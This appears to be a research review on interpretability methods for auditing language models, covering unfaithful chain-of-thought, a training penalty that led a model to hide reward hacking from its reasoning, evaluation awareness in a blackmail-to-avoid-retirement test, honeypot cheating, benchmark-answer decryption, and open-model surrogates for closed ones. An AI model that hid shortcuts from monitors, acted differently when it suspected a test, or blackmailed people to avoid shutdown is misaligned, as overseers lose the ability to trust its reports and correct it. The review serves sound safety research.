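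In contrast, Denamganaï found that a linear probe could often detect from the activations whether a hint had changed the answer. The two teams used different hints and models. Denamganaï's probe also read the activation just before the answer, while Bazzani and Mossing read the one at the square, when the model may not yet have settled on an answer. Training a probe at the square would show whether the information is missing there or the NLA's description omits it.

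Some information is available only in other layers. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that each kept a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA identified the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer it was trained on. Giving the NLA activations from 28 layers at once helped with these words. In the hidden-objective audit, the choice of layer also determined whether the explanations mentioned reward models.

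They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly because the explanations became vaguer. One explanation changed from a detailed but partly invented account of a Korean language club to "Academic event or presentation announcement". Accuracy alone is a poor target because an NLA can improve its score by making vaguer claims. Limiting the new reward to a final 50 iterations made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

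### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers can test whether that text mentions what influenced the answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

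These models are old now, and later ones may behave differently. But the test shows why a plausible chain of reasoning is weak evidence that nothing else affected the answer. The reasoning can still be useful for monitoring a model over many tasks. If a model mentions a hint 25 per cent of the time, and each case is independent, the chance that it mentions the hint at least once in ten cases is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

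Real cases may not be independent, though. A model that has learned to leave out one kind of influence could do so every time.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Researchers can look for signs of reward hacking in the solution itself, so they can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

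Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but hacking-related features became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 per cent increase applies to their number. It would have mentioned about 89 in its reasoning and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioned about 80 and left out 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a small improvement, although the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving out roughly four times as many.

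In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant under the penalty. The penalty is therefore a likely cause of the decline, although the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in *CoT Monitoring*, after deliberately making a monitor of the written reasoning part of the training reward. Light training with this reward made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much they hid their intentions from the monitor and still took shortcuts at a significant rate.

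*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a way to predict which rewards will cause such problems. They arise when one reward conflicts with the reasoning that another requires. In one example, a model must track coin flips while a penalty discourages long reasoning, so it adopts abbreviations that people can't confidently interpret. Google's penalty seems to fit this account, because a model could avoid it by not writing about a shortcut while still benefiting from that shortcut.

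### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

If planted mechanisms are unusually easy to find, tests on them will make methods look better than they are. This is clearly a problem for compiled networks, because their weights are mostly zero and a second model can often turn them back into a program. InterpBench reduces the problem by using networks whose weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. When ACDC pruned the InterpBench networks, their accuracy also changed more like that of ordinarily trained networks than the accuracy of compiled networks did. Gupta and colleagues also saw signs that circuits are harder to find in InterpBench networks than in compiled ones. InterpBench networks still differ from ordinarily trained ones in some ways, as their unusually small gradients show.

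The hidden-objective audit has a different bias. The invented documents described the model's flaw in plain English, which may have made the flaw especially easy for an NLA to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to express some information. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. An aim that develops gradually, without any document describing it, could also be hard to express.

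But planting a property can also make it harder to find. The audited model was trained to conceal what it was doing, and most audits failed. Bersia and Gaintseva found that activation oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about a secret word than on models trained to hint at it. How researchers plant a property may matter as much as the planting itself, so they should test a method on several model organisms made in different ways.

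Researchers can also test these methods on faults that nobody trained into a model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one test, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

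Agreement between two methods that work so differently is good evidence, but the researchers had no known answer to check it against. They knew for certain only what the tool returned and what Opus reported, and had to infer the steps in between.

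## Checking whether a model treats a simulated test as real

Researchers can't safely wait to see whether a model will blackmail someone, so they test it in an invented situation where it could. In Anthropic's blackmail test, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use as an example, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. The test records whether the model threatens Kyle to avoid being retired.

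In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail an engineer named Kyle, and it did not mention in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced an explanation of its activations that included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that explanation is right, the transcript shows how Opus behaves when it recognises that a situation is staged, and it may treat a real engineer differently.

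Behaviour in a simulated scenario is therefore a proxy for behaviour in use, and it is a good one only if the model processes the scenario as it would a real case. Suppose the model takes the scenario for a test in a share a of the runs. The rate of blackmail that researchers measure is then

$$r = a\,b_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,b_{\text{real}}$$

where $b_{\text{test}}$ is the rate in those runs and $b_{\text{real}}$ is the rate in the others. If a is 0.9, $b_{\text{test}}$ is 0 and $b_{\text{real}}$ is 0.1, the measured rate is 1 per cent, although the model blackmails people in 10 per cent of the cases it takes for real. If the two rates are equal, it doesn't matter how often the model recognises the test.

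Real models won't divide so neatly, because evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, probably comes in degrees. But the formula still separates how often a model recognises a test from how much that recognition changes its behaviour. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but under the formula a lower measured rate could come from a fall in $b_{\text{real}}$ or a rise in $a$.

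### Measuring something nobody can observe

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model took a scenario for a test. Psychologists can't directly observe anxiety or intelligence either, so they use construct validation, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. They predict what should change the hidden state, then check whether the measure changes as predicted. For instance, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should be higher just before an exam than a week afterwards.

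The score should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. If people score as more anxious whenever the questions use longer words, the questionnaire is partly measuring reading ability. Each check that a measure passes rules out some alternatives, but passing them all doesn't prove that the measure is right, because some other state might change in all the same situations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues validated an NLA-based measure of evaluation awareness on Opus 4.6 transcripts. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and generated an NLA explanation of the activation at each one. A language model then graded the explanations, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if the grader judged that any of the 50 referred to a test. A separate grader looked for awareness in what Opus had written.

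The grader had to distinguish explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's subject or format, such as a chemistry exam question. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97 per cent of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the explanations are true, and NLAs often confabulate.

### Three ways to change how test-like a situation is

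The team first compared tests with real use, because a model should be more likely to suspect a test when it is in one. The tests were seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The examples of real use were transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and of customers using Claude. The team also included customer conversations flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts, which can look like safety tests.

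The measure flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts, or 4 per cent, which the team treated as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in writing. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where Opus did so in more than 5 per cent of transcripts.

Both of the flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so the measure apparently responded to the topic. The noise floor is also uncertain. With 2 cases in 50, it could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 14 per cent, so a result of 6 per cent on an evaluation would be weak evidence of awareness.

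Next, the researchers steered the model by subtracting its activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a matching prompt that told the model it was being tested, then adding the difference to the residual stream at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure flagged more transcripts when they steered towards awareness and fewer when they steered away from it. This happened even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two question-and-answer benchmarks on which Opus never wrote about a test.

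Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab and wanted to know which of four compounds it was. The measure flagged the same share of transcripts or a smaller share on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

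An NLA that only recognised exam formatting would also flag fewer of the rewritten prompts, because the rewriting removed that formatting. Steering avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged, but it is somewhat circular, because the researchers added a vector representing testing to the activations and the NLA then described those activations as being about testing. This shows that the NLA can read such a vector, but it is weaker evidence that the NLA reads what Opus represents without steering.

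The measure passed all three checks, and no single flaw explains all three results. Another useful check would be to run it on real requests that look like tests, such as a student's pasted homework question. If the measure flagged those as often as it flags GPQA, it would be detecting the question format.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios similar to the blackmail test and found that their awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

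### Why the percentages are only relative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, because they showed that it moves in the right direction but not that its values match any true rate. If it flags 20 per cent of transcripts, Opus doesn't necessarily take 20 per cent of them for tests.

They also call the rule that one explanation in 50 is enough arbitrary. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1 explanation in 1,000, and its errors were independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly flagged would be

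$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

which is about the size of the noise floor. Reading 500 tokens from each transcript would raise this to about 39 per cent without any change in the model.

The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure flagged fewer transcripts than the grader that read Opus's words. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and Opus mentioned the test in only a small part of them. If signs of awareness appeared at 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 78 per cent of the time. Sampling more tokens wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the explanations didn't mention a test even for tokens right beside Opus's remarks about one.

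### Asking the model, or using a probe

A simpler measure is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA because the question prompts the model to reread the conversation and combine clues it hadn't combined while responding, and because the model may not answer honestly. They speculate that an NLA is less able to make new inferences because it receives only one activation.

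Asking a model whether it was being tested can give a very different result from waiting for it to mention a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. The rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so someone who only read the transcripts would have concluded that awareness was declining.

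A linear probe is another option, and takes much less compute than an NLA. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for each of six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, every probe distinguished benchmark questions from real chatbot conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

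But the probe barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did about as well. This was partly because the models hardly ever mentioned tests. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses received the lowest possible score for written awareness, which left little variation to predict.

Researchers can mistake a model's response to format for awareness of being tested, whether they use probes or question the model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on a set that included casually written tests and real requests written like benchmark questions, because it had mostly been classifying the format.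 Across the models, only 1 of the 15 correlations between six awareness-related measures was significant.

When two measures disagree, there is usually more than one possible explanation.

| Disagreement | Possible explanations | A way to distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| The model says it was a test, but the NLA gives no sign of it | The question prompted the idea, or the NLA missed the relevant tokens | Read more activations from just before the model's decision |
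| The NLA refers to a test, but the model says the situation was real | The NLA confabulated, or the model's answer is dishonest | Run the NLA on a real conversation with a similar format and topic |
| The probe indicates a test, but the NLA and the model don't | The probe detects format, or the model represents the test in a way that neither puts into words | Give real requests the format of a test, and tests the format of real requests |

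Averaging the measures into a single awareness score would hide these differences.

### A model trained to mark the tests it recognises

Construct validation substitutes for a known answer. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training a model organism to signal in a secret code when it has recognised a test.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI. According to the documents, Guild's X100 models add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After this training, Qwen began to use the symbol, especially when a system prompt identified it as an X100 model. But it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested, so the researchers had another model remove those passages from its reasoning, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions.

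The resulting organism rarely wrote about tests, except on some capability benchmarks. It used the symbol on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 14.8 per cent of real chatbot conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, telling the model it was in an evaluation raised its use of the symbol from 5.0 to 94.3 per cent. When the prompt said it was not in an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every dataset in that comparison, so the symbol depends on more than the format of the question.

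Without such a statement, the symbol mostly tracks one kind of awareness, the recognition of exam questions. The organism tended to use it on prompts that the original Qwen had identified as test questions, and was slightly less likely to use it where the original had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. On scenarios of the same kind as the blackmail test, the organism used the symbol only 0.2 per cent of the time, and 0.4 per cent when told outright that it was in an evaluation. The symbol can therefore show whether a method detects that a model has recognised an exam question, but it is of little use for testing whether a method detects the suspicion that matters most in Kyle's case.

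The team then tested whether ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle could predict the symbol from earlier activations. They built all of these on the original Qwen, so none had information about what the symbol meant. The methods generally worked best just before the model began its reasoning. The table shows the scores at that point for the best version of each method, where 0.5 is again chance.

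| Test set | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method was reliable across all four sets, and even these scores overstate how well the methods work, because they come from the versions that scored best. The BBH scores are the least informative, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97.

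The activations may still contain the information despite the poor scores. The organism nearly always made the same choice about the symbol when the prompt was repeated, so something in its processing of the prompt must largely determine the choice. Its extra training may have changed how it represents tests, in which case methods built on the original Qwen would have measured the wrong thing. A probe trained on the symbol itself could check this. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs, so nobody yet knows whether the measure that worked on Opus would do better here.

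Earlier model organisms used a more natural signal. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* found that such models put nearly all their awareness into words by default, and that substantial unspoken awareness appeared when they had to answer without reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled a similar model's reasoning until they could find no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often.

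### Whether awareness changes behaviour

These organisms act differently in tests because researchers trained them to, so they can't show how often other models do so. But Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes clear cases in which Opus recognised the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Researchers often study the effect by telling a model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when it was told in a single line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

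Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a set of honeypots, even without the added line. But it still took shortcuts on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did. A simulated test could exaggerate an improvement in this way. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

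A larger comparison at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models were less likely to behave well in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. The correct purpose and a false one shifted the rate in opposite directions.

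The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistook a test of caution for a test of persistence might try harder to get round a restriction. This could also help explain the result for Fable 5.2, because peralice added a line that described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

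Steering experiments have also had conflicting results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic suppressed features for fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But when Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards representing its situation as real use, it became less likely to go along with harmful requests, and it became more likely to when they steered it towards representing its situation as a test. Steering with random vectors had neither effect.

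A steering vector meant to reduce a model's awareness of being tested may change other behavior too. A model that is less suspicious of tests may also be less suspicious of users. That would fit the results for Claude Mythos Preview in *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, where steering against awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering strategies from Anthropic's reports on the open model Kimi-K2.5. Only one transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness.

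Developers now report how often they detect awareness of a test, but readers also need to know how it affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge found that internal readings connected awareness of a test to something the model did, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In the earlier formula, the card gives a rough idea of $a$ but not of the difference between $b_{\text{test}}$ and $b_{\text{real}}$.

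Hsu and Arnesen compared tests directly with real use, which avoids having to measure awareness. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use. The comparison works for warnings and restrictions because agents encounter them all the time. There may be no real cases of blackmail to compare with, so researchers still have to rely on indirect measures of whether the model treated Kyle as real.

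## Studying an open model in place of a closed one

Outside researchers can't apply most of these methods to the leading commercial models, because the developers keep the weights private. An API, which lets other software send prompts to a model, returns the model's text and at most the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens. According to *Surrogate Fidelity*, the Claude and GPT-5 models don't provide any log-probabilities. So outside researchers mostly study open models and hope their findings also hold for closed ones. A replacement model learns from the original network's activations, but an open model may differ from the closed one in both architecture and training data.

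### Four levels of agreement

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper from a team at Meta, calls the open model the surrogate and the closed one the target, and measures their agreement at four levels.

- **Prediction fidelity** is how well the two models' answers agree, including how strongly each model favours its answer.
- **Attribution fidelity** is how well they agree on the effect of deleting the same piece of the prompt.
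- **Mechanistic fidelity** is how well their internal responses to the deletion agree. Measuring it requires the weights of both models.
- **Cross-level fidelity** is how well the surrogate's internals predict the target's attributions. Measuring it requires only the surrogate's weights.

The levels loosely follow the causal ladder, from observing outputs to intervening on the input. Each score is the squared correlation ($r^2$) between two lists of numbers.

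### Reading a hidden vector through two probabilities

The first two levels need only the probabilities of two possible answers. Let z be the model's final activation after normalisation, and $u_t$ the column of the unembedding matrix for token t. The token's logit is the dot product $z \cdot u_t$, and its log-probability is

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)$$

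C depends on every token in the vocabulary, so nobody can calculate it from a handful of log-probabilities. But it is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

The difference ℓ is called the log-odds. It is a linear readout of z, meaning it gives the position of the hidden vector along one direction, v.

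Suppose a passage includes the date a bridge opened, and the question is whether the bridge opened before 1940. The model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.09, so the log-odds are ln(0.90/0.09), or 2.30. Removing the sentence with the date changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, and the log-odds fall to ln 2, or 0.69. The sentence's attribution is the difference, 1.61.

Inside the model, the deletion has changed z by some vector Δz, and the attribution is

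$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

If z had only two numbers and v were (1, 0), changes of (1.61, 0) and (1.61, 10) would give the same attribution, and a change of (0, 10) would give none. An outsider therefore learns exactly how z changed along v, but nothing about changes in the other directions. In practice, the readout is only approximately linear because the team adds up the probabilities of several spellings, such as "true" and "TRUE".

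### What eleven models agreed on

The team compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of passages with yes-or-no questions. It deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt, including the instructions and the question. It had access to the internals of five models and used the other six, including three large Llama models, through APIs.

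| What the team compared | Pairs of models | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | All | 0.72 |
| Attributions | All | 0.45 |
| Average attention to each sentence | Open | 0.90 |
| How far each deletion moved z | Open | 0.84 |
| How closely the movement aligned with v | Open | 0.20 |
| One model's average attention and another's attributions | Open | 0.005 |

For an open model paired with one behind an API, the medians were 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for attributions. Two models can evidently attend to the same sentences without those sentences affecting their answers in the same way. Attention scored low partly because it is never negative, while an attribution can be. Average attention scored 0.20 against the absolute size of the attributions. For sentences from the passage alone, the size of the change in the surrogate's z after a deletion was a better predictor of the size of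 the target's attribution, at 0.43.

An attribution score of 0.45 is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. The team estimated the floor by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the correct answer and both models' answers were the same. This gave an $r^2$ of 0.175, because deleting the question tends to move any model away from its answer. The team estimated the ceiling by running every model five more times, and found that random variation alone would still have allowed a score of at least 0.91. On passage sentences, the floor was 0.02 and the observed score was 0.40, so the models rely partly on the same evidence.

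The same check weakens one of the stronger results, the 0.84 for how far z moved. Most of that figure remained after shuffling among sentences with the same role and position, because deleting part of the instructions moves z a long way in every model. On passage sentences alone, the figure was 0.60.

### Agreement on the right answer

An earlier version of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" how much models agree on why an answer is right. The November revision qualifies this conclusion because the team found that much of the prediction score comes from both models answering correctly.

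If two models' log-odds average 5 when the answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and vary randomly and independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2, their $r^2$ across questions split evenly between the two answers is $(25/29)^2$, or about 0.74. Among questions with the same answer, $r^2$ is zero, so one model's confidence doesn't help predict the other's. Attributions largely avoid this problem because subtracting one log-odds value from another removes the average.

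| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

When the comparison is limited to a single answer, the gap between predictions and attributions nearly disappears. It reverses in the last two rows, but keeping only questions that both models got right also narrows the range of log-odds, which can itself lower a correlation. So the original claim that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons was too simple. Prediction fidelity is still good for choosing a surrogate, since pairs of models that scored high on it also tended to score high on attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

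### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average over thousands of questions hides cases where a surrogate works well. One study used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which passage sentence mattered most to GPT-4o, and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the same sentence was most influential for both models on 82 per cent of questions, compared with 47 per cent for the rest. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o on 63 per cent of the top third, so a good part of Qwen's success could be achieved without a model. Ranking questions by Qwen's confidence didn't help identify where the two models agreed.

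The surrogate is least useful for explaining the target's mistakes. On the top third of questions, when one of the six API models was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models shared a top sentence only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 80 per cent when both gave the same wrong answer. A surrogate that is more accurate than the target is likely to mislead auditors about the target's errors, which are usually what they care about most.

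Agreement between models also depends on how the team changes the input. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.72. On a harder benchmark, the team replaced the instructions with alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on predictions (0.84) but hardly at all on these shifts (0.10), although both come from OpenAI.

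These results cover only multiple-choice or yes-or-no tasks on models that are now old, and they exclude Claude and GPT-5 because their log-probabilities weren't available. When a model is nearly certain, an API may leave out the less likely answer. The BoolQ scores exclude those cases, so they cover a closed model's most confident answers poorly. Deleting a sentence shows what evidence an answer depends on, but not which circuit uses that evidence.

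### Whether features and circuits recur

Some evidence suggests that findings about one model's internals carry over to other models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists early examples, such as neurons that detect curves in many image models, and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports similar circuits for several tasks in Pythia models of different sizes and at different points in training. The Pythia models share a design and training data, so findings should carry over between them more easily than between models that differ in both.

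Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single set of sparse features for four small models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder. The shared features explained 80 per cent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83 per cent for sparse autoencoders trained on each model separately. Descriptions of features often held across models, but only 17 per cent of features had a shared description clear enough to test.

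Features with similar meanings in different models did not always have similar effects. Scores for how well a feature's inputs and outputs fitted its description correlated at only about 0.5 between models. Training also rewarded features for reconstructing one model's activations from another's, which produced some of the agreement between models. To add a fifth model, Ognev and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained a new encoder and decoder on that model's activations. This worked well for several models, but an outsider can't do it for a closed model because they can't access its activations.

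Similar activations can also result from the architecture alone. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models from eight families using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two models place the same pairs of prompts close together. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after that point. Usama and Chang infer that findings about how models process input should transfer between models, while findings about later reasoning probably won't.

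The first half of that inference looks weak, because networks with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained networks overall. High similarity in early layers is therefore not evidence that two models learned the same mechanism. The second half is also uncertain. The paper elsewhere reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop must depend heavily on how one divides the network.

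Direct comparisons show that models can use different mechanisms for the same ability. GPT-2 small completes sentences about John and Mary with a circuit of 26 attention heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, does the same task by shifting each name one position forward and relying mainly on a hidden state at its 39th layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that even models of about a billion parameters don't share a single circuit for a given ability, and compares this to vertebrates and octopuses evolving sight separately.

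Size is another obstacle. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) describes a 2023 attempt to analyse circuits in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The standard techniques worked, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned version

Transfer should be easiest when the closed model is a fine-tuned version of an open one, as when a company adapts Llama for its own product. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relied on this kind of transfer when it used an SAE trained on a base model to study fine-tuned versions. It cites several studies in which fine-tuning reused existing mechanisms.

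Interventions developed on one model partly carry over to a related model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) took vectors that represent an instruction from fine-tuned models and added them to the base versions. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level the vectors achieved in the fine-tuned ones. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning in instruction-tuned models gave the corresponding base models only 28 to 38 per cent of the gain from vectors trained on the base models.

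Probes also need rechecking after fine-tuning. When Heidari and colleagues built their evaluation-awareness probe at each stage of Olmo's training, the directions from the three later stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to these, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. Those values are far above chance, but low enough to affect a probe trained on the base model and never updated.

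In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open chat models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests a model should refuse, then applied them unchanged to altered versions of those models. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely mattered, but after fine-tuning with small adapters, a probe's score fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all the updates, drops of this size affected 57 per cent of the probes for personal information but only 8 per cent of those for refusal.

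The information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But realignment requires the updated model's activations, so someone who has only the open base model can't repair the probe or find out whether it needs repair.

### What to measure before transferring a claim

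*Surrogate Fidelity* recommends testing a surrogate at the level of the claim. Together with the other results, this suggests a procedure for an outsider:

1. Choose an intervention that matches the claim. Deleting sentences suits a claim about which evidence a model relies on, while rewording the instructions suits a claim about how it responds to them.
2. Run it on both models, using the kind of prompt the claim is about, and report the results separately for each correct answer and for the target's errors.
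3. Compare the agreement with a floor from shuffled data, a ceiling from repeated runs, and a simple method such as word overlap.
4. Look for the internal finding in several open models from different families. If it fails to recur among them, there is little reason to expect it in the closed one.
5. Use the finding to predict how the closed model will respond to a new change in its input, then make the change.
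6. Repeat the tests when the closed model changes. Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but their attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from two months earlier.

If a model provides no log-probabilities, one can ask it the same question many times and count the answers. This is slower, and it reveals little when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

A successful prediction in step 5 makes the claim about the model's internals more credible, but different mechanisms could still produce the same response. Studying an open model also can't reveal something that only the closed model's training put there. If a company's model had learned a hidden aim like the one planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku, studying Qwen would not uncover it, even if the two models agreed closely on BoolQ. Finding it would require someone with access to the closed model's weights to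 examine that model.
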